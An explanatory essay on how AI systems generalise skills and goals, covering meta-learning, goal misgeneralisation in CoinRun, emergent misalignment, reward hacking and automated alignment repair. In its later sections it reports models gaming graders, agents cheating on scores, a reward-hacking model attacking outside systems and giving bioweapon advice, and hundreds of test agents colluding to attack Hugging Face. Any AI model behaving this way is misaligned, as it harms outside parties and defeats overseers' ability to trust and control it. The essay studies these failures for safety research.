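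In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) gave 25 people 14 examples in a language of this kind, then ten new instructions. The participants answered exactly right 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% of the time when the answer was longer than any they had seen. About a quarter of their mistakes came from treating every word as a colour, which here would mean answering "dov zan" with a blue circle and one other circle.

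Lake and Baroni then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on a long series of such puzzles. Each puzzle had its own randomly generated rules, so memorising what a word meant did not help. The network had to get better at working out meanings from a few examples and combining them. This kind of training is called meta-learning, or learning to learn. During the test, the network's weights stayed fixed and it had only the examples it was given.

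The network was right 82.4% of the time, and 77.8% on the longer answers. It matched people closely partly because the researchers had mixed humanlike mistakes into its training at roughly the rate people made them. More impressively, when the network always gave its most likely answer, its best training run got everything right, and it could also work out rules that hadn't come up in training. A similar network without the meta-learning was far worse at predicting people's answers.

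So Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection is wrong about what networks can do, but it holds up better for what they do by default, since the skill came from training designed to produce it. Networks trained this way also had error rates below 1% on standard tests where, for instance, a network sees "jump" once and must then carry out "jump around right twice and walk thrice". These tests used new words and new combinations of words, but not new kinds of sentence. The network is a model of adult ability, and Lake and Baroni don't claim that children acquire that ability this way.

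### Copying human judgements of similarity

Engineers could also try to give a network the human sense of which things belong together. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) point out that image networks are good at small distinctions, such as between breeds of dog, but poor at large ones. People group lizards with other animals, but one standard network placed them close to plants and fruit because the images had similar colours, textures or backgrounds.

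The researchers started with an existing collection of human answers to an odd-one-out question: which of these three pictures is least like the others? From these they adjusted a large "teacher" network. If the network represents a picture as a list of numbers *x*, the adjusted version is

x′ = Wx + b

The researchers trained *W* and *b* so that the similarities between pictures matched people's choices, including how unsure people were, while changing the teacher's finer distinctions as little as possible. They then used the teacher to answer the same question for a huge number of new sets of three pictures, which turned a modest amount of human data into a much larger training set. Finally, they trained other networks to reproduce the teacher's answers.

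After this training, the networks picked the same odd one out as most people in 66–69% of cases on broad categories, up from about 35–57%. That was higher than the 62% agreement between one person and the rest. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much more general model, scored 61.3%, so the language it had learned from didn't supply all of this structure. It was a leading model in 2025, and newer ones may do better. The test measures how a model groups things, not whether it copes with strange pictures.

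The gains in robustness were smaller. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks tend to get wrong, accuracy rose by 5.6 percentage points on average and 9.5 at most. A standard classifier still got only about 15% of these photographs right. All the models improved at recognising, for example, poodles as dogs after learning "dog" from other breeds. On noisy or blurred images, accuracy rose by 1.8 points on average but fell slightly for some models. SigLIP2, the most recent network tested and one of the strongest, barely changed or got worse on unusual pictures.

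It's also unclear how much of the benefit came from the human judgements. Muttenthaler and colleagues repeated the procedure with a teacher model that had not been trained on them. In tests where a network had to learn a category from one example, most of the improvement remained, and the human data added a small but consistent amount. Google DeepMind (2025), where several of the researchers work, described the results as a step towards more trustworthy AI when *Nature* published them in November 2025. The results are a step in that direction, but a network that groups animals as people do can still misclassify a noisy photograph.

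### More data, or something else?

The 2021 picture scores come from old models, and today's far larger ones may well beat people on all 17 sets. The puzzle games described earlier give more recent evidence about new combinations. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 shows that frontier models can recombine what they have learned, but Claude Opus 5's trouble with less familiar combinations of rules suggests that the skill doesn't always carry over to other puzzles.

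A lack of training data explains much of the earlier gap in accuracy between models and people on distorted pictures. It explains less well why models make different mistakes from people, because models trained on hundreds of times more pictures often made mistakes that were no more humanlike than before. Inductive bias seems a better explanation for this difference. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* describes deep learning's weak biases as a well-known limitation, which means it needs implausible amounts of data, and suggests meta-learning as a way to supply stronger ones. Lake and Baroni's network, for example, acquired a useful bias through practice, without any special design.

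Dupoux and colleagues would say that the machine should keep learning after training. None of these experiments tried that, so they can't show how much it would help. Lake and Baroni showed that a network with fixed weights can handle some kinds of novelty, but they knew the test would consist of new words and rules and could design the practice around it. Designers can't prepare a robot this way for a distortion or combination that nobody has thought of.

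## Do goals carry over as well as skills?

If designers did manage to prepare a robot for conditions that nobody had thought of, it would keep its skills almost anywhere, and a great deal would depend on what it used them for. A courier robot that gets lost in a new town may simply get stuck. But if it finds its way easily and learned in its home town that every parcel goes to the yellow house, it will deliver the whole town's medicine to one family.

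Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) make the same point in general terms in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. An agent that keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal can use those skills to bring about a very bad result, whereas one that loses its skills can only cause accidents through incompetence.

### The coin that moved

Langosco and colleagues tested this with CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent runs and jumps past monsters and other obstacles. The agent starts at the left and gets 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a few sequences of moves. But in training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

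The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

*CoinRun* (2023) describes a repetition with 100,000 training levels, in which the agent collected the moved coin about 59% of the time. A simple baseline agent collected it 55.5% of the time, since the coin often lies in the agent's path anyway. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned not to die or get stuck.

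The reward function was exactly what the designers wanted. But "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same points on every training level, so the reward didn't favour either, and going right was apparently easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues compare this with evolution, which left people wanting food and love more than descendants.

It is not always obvious that an agent has a goal at all, so they also give a formal test. Let τ be the path the agent takes in the new conditions. Goal misgeneralisation has occurred if the reward there is low and, on average,

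p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

Here p_agent is the probability of the path if something is pursuing one of a range of possible goals, and p_device is the probability of the same path if something is following a fixed rule without a goal. On a small grid, the calculated probability of being goal-directed was 99.99% for a program that walked efficiently to where the goal used to be, and about 7% for one that got stuck when its starting point changed. The calculation is impractical for anything much larger than a grid.

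The agent's value function also learned a wrong goal, different from the one the agent acted on. It gave high values to the end of the level, and whether the coin was there made no detectable difference. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, it did so all 114 times it got there, even though its value function gave the highest value to the spot just before the wall.

An agent can also learn to pursue the means to a reward more than the reward itself. In another game, agents collected keys to open chests and earned points only for opening chests. During training, there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed this ratio, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

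Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to look for them anywhere. A maze game needed much more variety. The agent kept heading for the usual corner until the reward had appeared across quite a large area. The designers already knew which two goals the agent might confuse in each game, but with a household robot they would have to guess.

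### Insecure code

Language models can also learn more from their training than anyone intended. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. This effect, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general, is called emergent misalignment.

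*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the two controls in that experiment. One set of models was trained on secure answers to the same requests. Another was trained on the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither set became broadly misaligned, so the misalignment seems to have come from the assistant giving insecure code to a trusting user without disclosing the flaws, rather than from the code itself. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

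Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found that it was not limited to code. They trained GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight other fields, including law, health and car maintenance. When a user who needed money quickly asked the model trained on bad car advice for ideas, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice. The effect also appeared when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers. In other work they cite, a fairly small model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining almost perfectly coherent.

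Wang and colleagues could reverse the misalignment quickly. Training on about 120 examples of secure code cut the rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%, and training on a similar amount of correct health advice cut it to 0.5%. But the model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code, so this training stopped the bad behaviour from spreading beyond code without fully removing the original habit.

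Dubiński and colleagues suspected that such remedies might hide the problem. They trained models on a mixture of good and bad examples, then asked them the usual test questions with and without a cue from the bad examples. For instance, some models had trained on recipes that were poisonous only if they contained fish. The researchers gave these models messages from a user who was bored on either a road trip or a fishing trip.

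| Model and training | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | Misaligned answers, with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes | 0% | 8.7% on the fishing question |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% good conversation | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | Near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near zero | 7.1% |

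Training on good examples after the bad ones worked far better than mixing the two. Still, a rate of 0.41% is about one misaligned answer in 240, from a model that would pass the ordinary test. The last row also qualifies the original experiment, because one of its harmless-looking controls proved harmful for GPT-4.1. GPT-4o trained on the same data gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time with that cue.

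Another remedy is inoculation prompting. During training, developers add an instruction that makes the bad behaviour look permitted or expected, so that the model is less likely to learn it as its default. They remove the instruction when the model is put into use. This largely worked on ordinary questions, but wording that resembled the instruction could bring the bad behaviour back, even when it meant the opposite. Results improved when the model had been trained on its own answers. GPT-4.1 then behaved well with similar or opposite wording, but the exact training instruction still produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time.

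All these rates may depend on details that nobody meant to test. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found at first that a few good examples cured a misaligned model almost immediately, but much of this effect came from a difference in answer length. Once the lengths were evened out, the same model could be made misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. So Wang and colleagues' quick cure may be easy to undo.

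### Learning to cheat

In CoinRun, the agent learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. In reward hacking, the reward itself is flawed, and the agent scores well by exploiting the flaw. For example, a model that has to write a working program might instead find a way to make the automatic check report success.

OpenAI connects the two problems with the example of an image network that seems to diagnose disease from X-rays but has learned to recognise which hospital took them. A language model can similarly learn to pursue whatever its grader rewards instead of what its designers wanted, and the difference shows only in situations where the two goals lead to different behaviour.

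In a study published in November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that reward hacking spread to other misconduct in the company's own production training. Dubiński and colleagues report that after one remedy, further training on human ratings, the model still misbehaved in some contexts. They report that another, inoculation prompting, which here meant telling the model that cheating was allowed, substantially reduced the spread. Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training its products.

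Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) later ran a larger experiment. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, they trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus in 80 production environments they knew were hackable. They think this is roughly what a real training run would look like if Anthropic had made no serious effort to prevent cheating.

The finished model, called Hacker-Opus, had cheated during training and then did much worse things in simulations. It attacked outside companies' systems to steal an answer key, even after describing those systems as real. To satisfy a grader, it also gave advice on making biological weapons. Before this training, the same model never carried out an unauthorised attack.

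But Hacker-Opus seemed well behaved when there was no clear grader, or when misbehaving could not earn it a high score. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research. Its misconduct was therefore narrower than that of the models trained on insecure code, and harder to notice. Wang and colleagues had seen something similar on a smaller scale. A model they had trained to cheat at programming scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, yet it deceived people and undermined oversight more often than before the training.

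### Automated repair

A more hopeful result came from the Anthropic Fellows Program in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner assigned AI agents to fix other models. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten failures one at a time, including deception, flattery, power seeking and reward hacking. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on a small model and compared results.

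For each test, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the method had closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If a model gave honest answers 60% of the time before treatment and 90% afterwards, the method closed 0.3/0.4, or 75%, of the gap to 100%. Each failure had three to five such tests, whose scores the researchers combined with a geometric mean. A method that closed 81% of the gap on one test and 1% on another would score 41% with an ordinary average but 9% with a geometric mean, so an agent couldn't score well by improving on a single test.

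The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. An automated auditor, which invented new situations and held longer conversations, found improvement in almost every case. When the researchers had the agents improve only one test, the gains didn't carry over, just as a single coin position hadn't been enough in CoinRun.

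Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, while human researchers closed 20%. This comparison overstates the agents' advantage, because their figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The 28 researchers had up to eight hours to propose an idea and could not revise it after seeing results.

The repaired models also tended to get worse at following precise instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of the ten cases. Each drop was within the margin of error, but all ten models scored lower. The agents also sometimes cheated. Monitors caught them in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually rerunning the same method to get a higher score by chance, but none of those attempts was included in the reported results.

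In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours repairing an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The repaired model reached an alignment score of 65% with only about 2,400 training examples, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released.

This is good evidence that developers can fix failures they know how to measure. Chen and colleagues don't claim more, and they didn't check whether the improvements would survive a long period of reinforcement learning afterwards. That check matters because Hacker-Opus learned its misconduct in that kind of training. A test without a visible grader would also have revealed no misconduct for the repairing agents to fix.

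### Seven hundred agents

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents cooperated very effectively in an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts other people's AI models and data. They were among tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched to test how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent was meant to work alone, and OpenAI had accidentally given some of them impossible tasks.

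The investigators were two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI, which gave them more than a thousand records of what the agents had done and thought. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published text, but the investigators say it removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions, apart from omissions they point out.

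According to METR and Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents with impossible tasks were trying to get a passing mark anyway by finding out at Hugging Face how the automatic scorer worked.

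The agents organised themselves quickly. One divided up the work and assigned it to others, who passed parts of it on. They developed rules for sharing equipment, including ways to claim a job or tell others to stop, but these rules sometimes broke down and the agents came into conflict. Together they achieved things that the investigators think no single agent of similar ability could have.

Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the others. Recruiters looked for agents that were running out of time and pressured them to volunteer. By the definition used from the start, this was cooperation, since the agents acted for a joint benefit at a risk to themselves. But the sacrifice was often small. The recruiters argued that an agent had already spoiled its own score and had nothing left to lose.

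The public goods game counts payoffs only to the players. Scoring these agents the same way would show a high level of contribution but leave out the harm to Hugging Face.

The investigators found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would be useful and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Of 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack, more than 90% quickly took part. At least one agent refused. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the *Brief independent investigation* quotes the agent's reasoning, in which it called the plan malicious, and suggests that people should honour agents like it.

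Working in a group may itself make such conduct more likely. In a separate study, Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced solutions that were more effective but less aligned than those of single agents.

### Loyalty to the group

People do this too. If a hundred students discovered that their exam had no correct answers, they might start by sharing notes. Then one might find the examiner's office unlocked, and soon most of them would be going through the filing cabinets. Several would never have done this alone, but in a group each could tell himself that he was helping the others, and anyone who objected would seem to be letting them down.

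The earlier evidence suggests that loyalty of this kind is closely tied to human cooperation. People favour their own group, as Mineault and colleagues acknowledge. Nowak's model of group selection includes no benefit for treating other groups well. If sympathy depends on who counts as a friend, as Byrnes thinks, a machine that copied human sympathy perfectly could help its friends rob a stranger.

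However, the agents' loyalty differed from most human loyalty. They had no shared past, and many joined the attack soon after finding the message board. Many were copies of the same model with the same problem, which may have made agreement easy. They also don't seem to have been hostile to Hugging Face. Human groups that turn on outsiders often fear or hate them, whereas these agents wanted information that the company had. That is closer to the indifference that Soares worries about than to hatred.

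It also isn't clear where the inclination to help peers came from. The models may have picked it up from human writing, which has many examples of people standing by their comrades. It could also come from developers training assistants to help whoever asks, since most requests on the message board came from other agents.

### Human text, rewards or carelessness?

Someone who distrusts human data as a source of norms can point out that the models learned about villains from it. Wang and colleagues found patterns of activity inside GPT-4o that became stronger after the bad training. The most important one was also active when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters, which fits Marks and colleagues' view that training selects a character the model has already learned. Weakening this pattern reduced the misconduct.

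Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the likely sources of similar patterns in four other models and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning models on those documents did not reliably make them misaligned, but fine-tuning on the same content rewritten as instructions with answers caused misalignment. Perhaps this is because the answers are written in the assistant's role, so the model learns that it is supposed to be a villain rather than just that villains exist.

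So agents can learn bad conduct from human text, but reading it doesn't seem to be enough to make them behave badly. The incident is also evidence against the hope that a machine which has learned human norms will follow them. The agents knew the relevant norm, like Byrnes's observer at the ice cream queue, and even recognised that they were breaking it.

The evidence against reward training is stronger, because Hacker-Opus began attacking only after it had trained in hackable environments. Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward hacking is a plausible factor in the recent incidents. This doesn't show what caused the attack on Hugging Face, which involved another company's models. METR wants investigators to find out whether such behaviour can be traced to particular training runs, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

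Reward-seeking would explain why the agents tried so hard to fool the scorer. It explains less well why some of them risked their own scores for other agents, because an agent that cared only about its own reward would let another agent take the risk. Either those agents had really given up on passing, or something besides reward motivated them.

The experiment also concerns rewards that a model can earn by cheating, so it doesn't show that all training by reward has this effect. In Chen and colleagues' study, several of the methods that repaired models used rewards or preferences that favoured good answers over bad ones.

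The remaining possibility is that developers have been careless. OpenAI mistakenly gave agents impossible tasks and failed to keep the agents apart. Anthropic could not find a single root cause for security incidents involving its own models, but it found that the biased reasoning involved had become less common in newer models, which it thinks is due to better training environments. These cases, together with the simple remedy for CoinRun and the success of the automated researchers, suggest that much of the problem can be fixed without giving up human data or rewards.

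It is hard to know when the problem has been fixed. Anthropic admits that its checks before release gave no warning of misconduct this severe. Qi and colleagues say that ordinary tests of behaviour would hardly reveal what is wrong with Hacker-Opus, and they expect reward hacking to become harder to prevent as models improve. Better practice would therefore have to include better ways of detecting such problems. The pattern Wang and colleagues found is promising because it was already more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, before the model gave any misaligned answers.

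Developers could also apply the lesson of the moved coin to cooperation. An agent that has only worked in teams whose success harmed nobody has had no chance to learn whether it should serve the team or everyone affected. Developers would need to include training in which the team's success harms others, and reward the agent for refusing to help.
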